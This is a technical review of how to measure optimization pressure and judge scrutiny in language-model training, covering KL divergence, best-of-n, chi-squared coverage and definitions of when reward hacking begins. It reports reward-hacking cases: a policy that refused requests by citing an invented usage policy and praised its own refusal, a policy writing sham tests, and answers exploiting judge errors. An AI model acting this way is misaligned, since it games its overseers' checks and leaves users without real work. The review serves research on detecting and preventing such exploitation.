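# Measuring optimization pressure and judge scrutiny on a common scale

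## What a common scale would have to measure

Developers of language models often use one model to grade another. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and a second model, called the judge, scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is useful when no program can check an answer, as with medical advice or essays. But every judge makes mistakes, and an answer that the judge overrates gets the same reward as a good one. When a policy raises its score through the judge's errors without getting better at the task, researchers call this reward hacking or reward exploitation.

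Optimization pressure and judge scrutiny plausibly determine when that starts. Optimization pressure is how hard training has pushed the policy toward answers the judge scores highly. Judge scrutiny is the capacity and effort the judge applies to each answer. Researchers have no agreed unit for both. They measure pressure in training steps, sampled answers or distance from the starting model, and scrutiny in model size, length of reasoning or number of repeated judgments.

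In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 12,500 medical prompts. Each prompt came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three stronger models graded the trained model's answers by the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. The judge's score rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had only just begun to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The training score did not reveal these problems, since it peaked at or near the end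 of the run.

The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on. The gold reward is the measure of real quality that researchers check it against, such as a known correct answer or a much stronger judge. A gold reward can still be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a better reference rather than as the truth. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against one small reasoning judge and used the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The policy's gold reward kept climbing, but when they read the answers, they found that the gold judge was giving high marks to answers in which the policy refused the request, cited an invented usage policy that forbade it, and added a note praising its own refusal.

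In reinforcement learning, the policy samples answers, called rollouts, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. GRPO, the variant used in both of these studies, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. An answer is therefore reinforced only if its reward is above the group's average, and a single success among failures is reinforced strongly. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest.

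Under either method, high scores tend to go with real quality at first. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the two later diverge because strong optimization moves the policy toward kinds of answer that were rare in the judge's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate the scores of those answers.

### What a developer would do with it

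Suppose a developer plans to double the length of a training run. A judge that was reliable over the first half may not be reliable over the second. The developer can use a larger judge, let the judge reason for longer, or have it grade every answer several times, but needs to know how much extra scrutiny is enough. All of these options take substantial compute. Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judges on four eight-GPU machines, as many as they used to train the policy.

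Let P be pressure and S be scrutiny, each in any convenient unit, and let P\*(S) be the pressure at which exploitation begins under scrutiny S. To double P safely, a developer has to raise S until P\* has also doubled. If P\* = cS, doubling S is enough. If P\* = c√S, S has to quadruple. If P\* levels off as S grows, there may be no amount of scrutiny that is enough.

It helps to distinguish a conversion rate, a ratio and a predictor, which are easily confused. A conversion rate is the extra scrutiny that offsets one more unit of pressure with onset held fixed, and it may vary along the curve. A ratio makes the much stronger claim that P/S alone determines onset, so that exploitation always begins at the same value c. Only the first of the three curves above has that property. A predictor is any function of measurements on the two sides that forecasts onset. It needs no common unit and need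 not be a quotient. For example, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the starting policy produces a flawed answer by how often the judge accepts it.

A good predictor yields a conversion rate, because one can solve it for the scrutiny that leaves the forecast unchanged when optimization pressure changes. An accounting ratio alone does not. Liu and colleagues split their hardware evenly between policy and judge, but that split can't be used to predict onset until somebody shows that other runs with an even split go wrong at the same point.

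### Three requirements

The developer must be able to read the scale before or during the run. Finding the onset of exploitation by trial takes a lot of compute. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, used around 9,000 GPU-hours on 325 runs with small models to record how exploitation develops. A judge can be tested in advance on a fixed set of answers, but the policy changes during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, reports that one judge working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model producing them had become stronger. The review infers that audits before training may understate how often a policy will find exploitable errors, though it adds that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of some 150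 verifiers for robots, likewise distinguish a verifier's agreement with labels on fixed examples from its behaviour under a search for inputs that it scores wrongly.

The judge's verdicts during training are not enough to determine when exploitation began. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same record of verdicts is compatible with several different histories of correctness. Measurement during training therefore also requires an independent check on correctness, at least on a sample.

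A value on the scale should also mean the same thing across methods and models. Training steps don't meet this requirement, because one step covers 256 answers in the runs of Lyu and colleagues but 64 in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), and best-of-n has no steps. For the judge, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes selection error, which can be compared across methods. It is the probability that the judge prefers the worse of two texts of different true quality, with ties counting one half. Such an error makes best-of-n keep the wrong answer and can reverse the direction in which reinforcement learning pushes the model. Selection error still depends on which texts are tested, so comparing it between methods is safer than comparing it between early and late stages of one run.

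Finally, runs with equal values on the scale should have the same distribution of onset steps. Onset varies even between runs of the same setup. In one of Wang's pairings of policy and judge, four runs that differed only in their random seed crossed the same threshold at steps 30, 34, 41 and 45. Deng and colleagues accordingly predict a distribution of onset steps for each training recipe. If runs with equal values differ in onset by less than the scatter between seeds, the difference is not evidence against the scale.

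### When exploitation begins

All of this presupposes that onset is one thing. Researchers use at least four definitions.

The oldest definition puts the start of reward hacking at the peak of gold reward, as on the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) plotted against KL divergence (a measure of distance from the starting policy) and the best-of-n count. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses a similar definition, in which reward hacking occurs over an interval if acceptance rises while correctness falls. If the judge accepts a share p of answers and a share q of those are hacks, correctness is p(1 − q), which falls once the genuine share of accepted answers, 1 − q, shrinks faster in percentage terms than acceptance grows. A policy can therefore produce hacks from its first step but start reward hacking, in this sense, much later.

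*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) looks instead for falling agreement between the judge's verdicts and an answer checker. Its measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With TP for correct answers accepted, FP for wrong answers accepted, and TN and FN for wrong and correct answers rejected,

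MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)].

Because all four counts enter, the measure also registers a judge that starts rejecting good answers.

Other researchers set a threshold on newly accepted wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues follow one pattern of flawed answer at a time, such as a bare opening phrase with no solution after it. Onset is the point at which wrong but accepted answers of that pattern make up at least 5 percentage points more of all answers than at step 0, on two consecutive evaluations. Wang counts wrong answers only. If FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ its value at the start, the fooled fraction is

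h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

and onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.3, or in a stricter version 0.5, over two consecutive windows of five steps. The choice of denominator matters. A policy that solves more problems has fewer wrong answers left to count, which holds down the measure of Lyu and colleagues and leaves Wang's free to rise.

Deng and colleagues look for the first step at which at least half of all rollouts are hacks. They study programming tasks and classify each rollout by what the policy does, so a program that passes every hidden test still counts as a hack if the policy has also written itself a sham test.

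An invented run shows how much these definitions can differ. Each row gives counts per 100 answers. For simplicity, every wrong answer the judge accepts belongs to one pattern and counts as an exploit.

| Step | Accepted (proxy) | Correct (gold) | Wrong but accepted | MCC | Fooled fraction h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 40 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 62 | 60 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
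| 150 | 70 | 65 | 12 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 77 | 68 | 16 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 250 | 85 | 70 | 22 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 88 | 55 | 38 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 350 | 90 | 40 | 54 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 91 | 37 | 57 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

Agreement between judge and truth first drops below its starting level at step 100. The share of wrong but accepted answers is 5 points above its starting level from step 150, and h passes 0.3 at step 200. Gold reward peaks at step 250. Exploits make up half of all answers only at step 350, by which time the policy is no better than it was at the start. These five onsets come from the same run, and the latest takes three and a half times as many steps as the earliest.

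Real runs can be just as sensitive to how onset is defined. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the proxy reward, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, so that they could track the reward with and without it. They place onset at the point where the gap between the two rewards has passed a threshold and the planted shortcut appears in enough of the top-scoring answers. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds on every run. For a run with a bias toward a certain format, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. For another, with a bias toward certain words, all twelve onsets fell between steps 91 and 95. The definition matters a great deal when exploitation grows gradually, but little when it rises abruptly.

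The definitions are also useful for different decisions. A developer would want to stop training at the peak of gold reward, but finding that peak requires a gold measure that the policy has not also fooled. In the case of the invented usage policy, gold reward was still climbing, so this definition would have found no onset. A threshold on accepted wrong answers can give earlier warning, but training may still be helping when a run crosses it. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, h reached 0.3 before the accuracy of the training answers peaked. A scale that lines up runs under one definition may well not do so under another, so any claim for a scale has to state its definition and threshold.

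### Onset and plateau

Exploitation usually levels off late in training, at a plateau that has to be measured separately from onset. In the invented run, the plateau is about 55 wrong but accepted answers per hundred. With a different judge, exploitation might start at the same step but level off at 20, or start three times as late and still reach 55. More scrutiny could delay onset, lower the plateau, or both, and a developer planning a short run would mainly want the delay.

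Onset and plateau get mixed up when the onset threshold lies close to the plateau. Wang measured the plateau as the average of h over steps 101 to 150. For the strongest of the main judges, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was about 0.4, just below the stricter onset threshold of 0.5. Of four runs that trained the smaller policy against this judge, one crossed 0.5 at step 119, and the other three ended without crossing it, two at step 150 and one at step 250. If those three had already levelled off below 0.5, it would be a mistake to treat them as very late onsets. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset of any run that never reaches their threshold, which keeps such runs in the comparison but makes their recorded onset depend on how long the experimenter trained. Wang's statistical model instead treats these runs as censored, meaning that their onset is known only to lie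 beyond the last step. Wang also leads with the 0.3 threshold, which all the judges' plateaus exceed.

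## KL divergence and the best-of-n count

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by KL divergence, which compares the answers a policy gives now with those it gave at the start. It applies to any method that changes the answers, including best-of-n. If π₀(y) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) the probability that the optimized policy does, then

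KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the starting policy gives each half the time. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time. The divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. A policy that always answered A would have a divergence of log 2 = 0.69 nats, the maximum for this prompt. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the result from 0.37 to 0.51 nats. With many prompts, researchers average the divergence over the prompts.

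### The formula for best-of-n

The answers that best-of-n selects have a distribution of their own, and its KL divergence from the starting policy's follows from n alone. Give every answer a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to the judge's score. An answer drawn at random from the starting policy is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n answers lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹ where the starting policy has density 1. Therefore

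KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u under this density is −1/n.

| n | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 4.23 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 5.22 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 8.52 | 2.43 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 11.56 | 2.83 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 3.16 |

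An older measure of optimization counts bits. If only one random draw in 1,024 would do as well as the outcome achieved, the outcome counts as ten bits, one for each halving of the possible outcomes. This count is a KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure that keeps sampling until an answer's score reaches a threshold. If a share w of the starting policy's answers reach it, the divergence is exactly log(1/w). A threshold that takes 1,000 samples on average to reach therefore gives a divergence of 6.91 nats, compared with 5.91 for best-of-1,000. The divergence is smaller for best-of-1,000 because its winner is often not in the top thousandth.

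Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound, though many researchers had taken it to be exact. Its derivation assumes that answers never repeat and scores never tie. In the two-answer example, with A scoring higher, best-of-10 almost always returns A, and the true divergence is just under 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40 and keeps growing with n. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the formula is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones may not. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model answered questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the selected answer's probability ε under the starting policy. It stays close to the formula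 while nε is small and levels off near log(1/ε) once nε is large.

Ties matter especially with judges that only accept or reject. If such a judge accepts a tenth of the starting policy's answers and ties are broken at random, best-of-n can at most return a random accepted answer. Its divergence then never exceeds log 10 = 2.30 nats, whether n is 100 or 8,192, so n soon stops measuring pressure for this kind of judge.

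### Measuring KL during training

A trained policy has no such formula, and there are too many possible answers to sum over. Researchers instead sample answers from the trained policy and average log(π/π₀). Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The resulting estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative although a true KL divergence never is, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. A common alternative adds π₀/π − 1 to each log-ratio, which prevents negative estimates, but Amini and colleagues found that its variance can be unbounded. They recommend calculating, at each position in a sampled answer, the exact divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token. The models already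 produce these distributions, and this estimate is never noisier than the simple average.

Many developers also restrain the policy by subtracting the KL divergence, multiplied by a penalty coefficient, from the reward. The coefficient is a poor substitute for measured KL because its effect depends on the code. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that if a program puts the simple estimate into the training loss and differentiates it, the gradient is zero on average. The penalty then adds noise but doesn't restrain the policy. Differentiating the common alternative does restrain it, but for a single choice it minimizes the divergence with the two policies swapped.

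These differences affect training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four versions of the penalty in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics. Only the version that subtracts the simple estimate from the reward gave a correct gradient on average. It trained stably and produced better models. Putting the simple estimate in the loss made some runs unstable, and subtracting the alternative estimate from the reward led to collapse. The version popularized by GRPO, which puts the alternative estimate in the loss, was stable despite its biased gradient. Two runs with the same coefficient may therefore be under quite different pressure.

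### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how gold reward depends on KL divergence. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher, and they trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then took a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations, and optimized it against each judge, using either best-of-n or a reinforcement learning method called PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

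Gold reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of d = √KL because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They also set the starting policy's average reward to zero. Each method has its own pair of fitted constants, α and β. Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives the position and height of its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
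| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Gold reward on the best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of α/(2β), which one caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum reward itself. The whole gain is lost at twice that distance, or four times the peak KL. With reinforcement learning, the gain is lost at e times the distance of that curve's own peak, or about 7.4 times its peak KL.

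Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to 60,000, about 10 nats. The form predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning curve has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at zero, which can't be right, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

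For best-of-n, α and β changed smoothly as the judge grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every judge and only β fell. With α fixed, a lower β moves the peak further out. This gives a predictor in the sense used earlier, since a developer who has fitted the trend can estimate how far a policy may go against a judge of a given size. The predictor isn't a ratio, because the peak depends on the judge's size through β and, in reinforcement learning, through an exponential. If a better judge raises α/β by a tenth, the best-of-n peak moves out by a tenth in d, or 21% in KL. If α/β for reinforcement learning was 4, the same improvement moves that peak by 49% in d and more than doubles its KL. A trend in the logarithm of size also can't continue forever, because β would reach zero at some finite size and gold reward would then have no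 peak.

As d increases, the count n grows faster than KL does. Moving the best-of-n peak from d = 1.5 to d = 2 raises the best n from about 25 to about 150.

Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs. Above that, more data raised gold reward, though the constants followed less regular trends with data than with judge size. Four times as much data raised gold reward substantially, while going over the same data four times had no effect on it. The researchers suspected that two judges with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, but the results support this only weakly.

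The policy's size, by contrast, hardly affected where the peak fell. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimization, but the KL at the peak and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both. A test with a 3-billion-parameter judge gave similar results. If this held generally, KL would have the advantage of needing no correction for the policy's skill, but two sizes are too few to establish that. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves may break down for models that can.

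They also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The penalized policies reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but their gold reward at that KL was no better. In effect, the penalty stopped the policy early on the same curve. The researchers warn that the result may depend on the training settings, but it suggests that reducing pressure differs from improving the judge, which changes the curve itself.

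Replacing the judge during training should also change the curve. If developers divide a run of distance d into k equal stretches and train a new judge of the same quality for each, the fitted form becomes d(α − β log d + β log k), which peaks at k times the original distance. This assumes that α and β stay the same for each new judge and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail if the stretches become too short.

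### The same curve in other settings

Direct alignment methods train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate judge. The policy's own log-probabilities, relative to the starting policy's, take the judge's place. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on summarization. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under seven KL budgets, and used GPT-4's preference for the model's summary over the dataset's as the gold reward. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose budgets, quality peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

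The form d(α − β log d) fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the first form. The results support d = √KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which of the two curves in d is right.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the largest model and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated less. The two findings need not conflict, because in direct alignment one model acts as both policy and judge, so a larger model increases scrutiny as well as skill.

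*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence between proxy and gold reward in robots, without any training. The study used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate, for example by adding random errors of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. They then scored the chosen movements again with the accurate simulator to get the gold reward.

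In an apple-placing task, raising n from 5 to 50 increased the proxy reward of the chosen movements but lowered their gold reward. In a frying-pan task, raising n from 5 to 75 increased proxy reward from 0.119 to 0.196, while gold reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Both tasks were picked to show the effect, with ten episodes for each value of n. Over all 60 cases, raising n from 1 to 75 still increased the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, though an accurate simulator would have increased it to 49.8%.

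The study also shows why a larger n is risky. Khattar and colleagues took decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates and applied a rule that rejected any movement the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe. The rule still picked an actually unsafe movement in 95 decisions when choosing among the first five candidates, and in 161 when choosing among all 75. The number rose because the larger search found more of the same simulator's errors.

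### Where KL fails as a common scale

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to raise gold reward and to start lowering it. Best-of-n selects among answers the starting policy already gives, and its KL grows only with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on KL, so the true difference between the methods is, if anything, larger than in their plots.

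The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. Reinforcement learning still began with a wider gap between the two rewards and later peaked at a higher gold reward. Proxy reward also has a drawback as a scale, because a point from one judge may not equal a point from another.

Even within one method, some KL is unrelated to the judge. Suppose a policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training leaves it with "Certainly" every time. If the judge scores both openings equally, the change doesn't exploit the judge, but it adds 0.69 nats, slightly more than best-of-4 does. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. A run can therefore be safe at a high KL or unsafe at a low one.

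KL figures also depend on the unit researchers use, so comparing two studies means little unless both use the same one. The divergence for a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, as Tang and Munos set out. A policy that averages 0.01 nats per token is at 1 nat if its answers are 100 tokens long and at 5 nats if they are 500. If training makes answers longer, the total can rise while the average per token stays flat. The same problem arises with the robots. Best-of-50 adds at most 2.93 nats per decision, but an episode can contain 40 decisions, for a total of up to 117 nats.

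Even with the unit and the method fixed, KL measures only the pressure on the policy, not the judge's scrutiny. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-8,192 to one policy, Phi-3-Mini, with four reward models as judges. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy fell by 5.6% with a 1.4-billion-parameter judge and rose by 13.1% with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The formula gives a pressure of 8.01 nats in both cases.

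### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

KL is also insensitive to large increases in the frequency of rare answers, which exploitation often involves. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the optimized policy gives it once in a hundred. If the other answers keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is only 0.08 nats, less than a quarter of that in the first example, where the policy went from giving A 50% of the time to 90%. Yet the rare answer has become 10,000 times as common. If it is an exploit, it now makes up 1% of the policy's output, and the judge has probably seen few answers like it.

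KL averages the logarithm of π/π₀, which grows slowly. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)] − 1.

It is 0.64 in the first example and about 100 in the second, so it reverses their order. The average without the −1 is the coverage coefficient, C. Despite the name, a high C means the starting policy covers the optimized policy's answers poorly.

Let ε² be the mean squared difference between the judge's score and the true reward on answers from the starting policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the judge's average error on the optimized policy's answers is at most √(C·ε²), where C is the coverage. This bound combines pressure and the judge's accuracy in a single product. A developer can estimate ε² before training if some answers have known true rewards.

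For best-of-n, the density derived above gives C = n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Doubling n therefore adds about 0.69 nats of KL but roughly doubles coverage, so the judge's mean squared error must halve to keep the bound the same. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the judge is completely wrong about 1% of the starting policy's answers, so that ε² = 0.01. The bound on its average error is 0.23 at n = 10 and 0.71 at n = 100. From about n = 200, the bound is at least 1, the largest possible error, so it rules nothing out. In the worst case, the judge gives its highest scores to that 1%. A batch of 100 answers then has a 63% chance of containing at least one of these misjudged answers, in which case best-of-n selects one.

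Huang, Block and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy. Their bound has two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √(n·ε²), where ε² is the judge's mean squared error, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain an answer the judge overrates. Leaving out logarithms, the n that minimizes the sum grows as (1/ε²)^(1/3), so doubling it would require a judge with an eighth of the mean squared error. This gives a conversion rate between optimization pressure and judge accuracy, but only for the n that minimizes the bound, and gold reward may peak at a different n. The researchers did construct cases in which the loss grows as √(n·ε²), but how close an ordinary judge comes to that loss depends on where its errors lie.

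Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe the judge by r, the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's answers. If Δ is the gain in proxy reward and Δ* the gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

Δ* ≥ (1/r)·[Δ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

True reward is certain to have improved as long as the proxy gain exceeds the square root. For best-of-n with normally distributed scores, this guarantee lasts until n is about 55 if the correlation r is 0.9, and until about 20 if r is 0.8. These limits are cautious. If true reward and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed, gold reward keeps rising with proxy reward at any n, as Gao and colleagues show. Gold reward did fall in their own experiments, so the judge's errors must have behaved differently, for instance by having a heavier tail. Because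 r doesn't reflect that difference, it isn't enough on its own to locate the peak in gold reward.

Both groups recommend limiting chi-squared divergence instead of KL. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, likewise argue that a KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy from exploiting errors where the judge had little data, and they build a chi-squared penalty into DPO. The experimental results are encouraging but uneven. In the GSM8K test with the weakest judge, a chi-squared version of selection turned the 5.6% loss of accuracy into a gain of 0.9%. With the strongest judge, it made no clear difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as gold. The gold reward started at 16.4, then fell to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.8 with the best KL penalty and 16.9 with the best chi-squared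 penalty. In a simulation of pandemic policy, one of their four other environments, a KL penalty gave the best result.

These experiments all compare penalties, so they don't test whether runs with equal chi-squared divergence begin to exploit their judges at the same point. The measure also has a serious practical weakness as a scale. Coverage is at least e raised to the KL divergence, so at 10 nats it is at least 22,000. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the judge's error is then uninformative unless ε² is below 1/22,000. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, so it leaves the range where these guarantees are useful much sooner. Coverage is also harder to estimate from samples than KL, because a few answers with enormous ratios can dominate the average.

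## Training steps and rollout counts

Most reinforcement learning studies report the length of a run in training steps. A developer can read the step count from the training log, whereas KL has to be estimated from samples. But one step may contain sixteen judged answers or several thousand, so the count means little without the rest of the training recipe.

Each step of GRPO starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, and the judge scores them. A rollout's score relative to its group, called its advantage, determines how the training program adjusts the policy's weights. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

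*sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge only accepts or rejects, and accepts k of the G rollouts in a group, each accepted rollout has an advantage of √((G − k)/k). In a group of 8, that advantage is 2.65 if the judge accepts one rollout, 1 if it accepts four, and 0.38 if it accepts seven. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing.

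A run can use many rollouts without putting much pressure on the judge. If each rollout has a 5% chance of acceptance, about 66% of groups of 8 contribute nothing because every rollout is rejected, compared with 4% of groups of 64. When acceptance is this rare, training strongly reinforces each accepted rollout, including any that the judge accepted by mistake. This may be why Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts.

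### From steps to rollouts

The number of judged rollouts is the number of prompts per step times the number of rollouts per prompt times the number of steps. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to measure sampling compute. The number of judged rollouts varies greatly between studies of reward exploitation.

| Study | Rollouts per step | Steps | Judged rollouts |
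|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | 2 × 8 = 16 | 20 | 320 |
| Wang | 64 | 150 | 9,600 |
| Deng and colleagues, average run | usually 16 × 16 = 256 | 232 | about 59,000 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 32 × 8 = 256 | 300 | 76,800 |

Wang's runs have half as many steps as those of Lyu and colleagues, but an eighth as many judged rollouts. Large production runs differ even more. According to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), a typical run for a 32-billion-parameter model uses about 8,000 rollouts per step, so it passes 76,800 rollouts within ten steps.

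The word "step" is ambiguous too. Developers often split one large batch of rollouts into several smaller ones and update the weights after each, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. A step in a training log may therefore mean either a large batch or a single update. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a step can also be a single action, and one episode can contain up to 50 actions.

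Counting rollouts solves these problems but doesn't determine the optimization pressure. In the runs of 320 rollouts, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. But Lyu and colleagues trained one policy against a judge known to be exploitable and saw no exploitation after 76,800 rollouts. The starting policies probably explain most of the difference. In the 320-rollout runs, about 39% of answers were hacks that the judge accepted from the start. In the 76,800-rollout run, only 5 rollouts matched any of the flawed patterns the researchers were tracking.

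### What changes the pressure per step

Developers usually raise the learning rate when they use larger batches. Cheng and colleagues compared several rules for this and got the best results by scaling the rate with the square root of the batch size, starting from 10⁻⁶ at 1,024 rollouts per step. With a budget of about a million rollouts, a run at 1,024 per step has 1,024 steps, and its learning rates add up to about 0.001. A run at 8,192 per step has 128 steps with a learning rate 2.8 times as high, and its learning rates add up to about 0.00036. The judge scores the same number of answers in both runs, but if each update is proportional to the learning rate, the weights can move only about a third as far in the second.

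Learning rates are also hard to compare between studies. Deng and colleagues usually used 7 × 10⁻⁵, and Lyu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶. But Deng and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, and developers tend to choose higher rates for it.

Group size matters even when the total number of rollouts is fixed. Cheng and colleagues found that small groups improve the policy quickly but level off early, while larger groups keep improving it for longer. They conclude that sampling more rollouts at once can't simply replace training for more steps. Deng and colleagues observed that larger groups can also make exploitation start earlier. If the policy produces an exploit once in a thousand rollouts, a step with 256 rollouts has a 23% chance of containing it, and a step with 1,024 has a 64% chance. Some of this acceleration would disappear if researchers measured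 onset in rollouts instead of steps.

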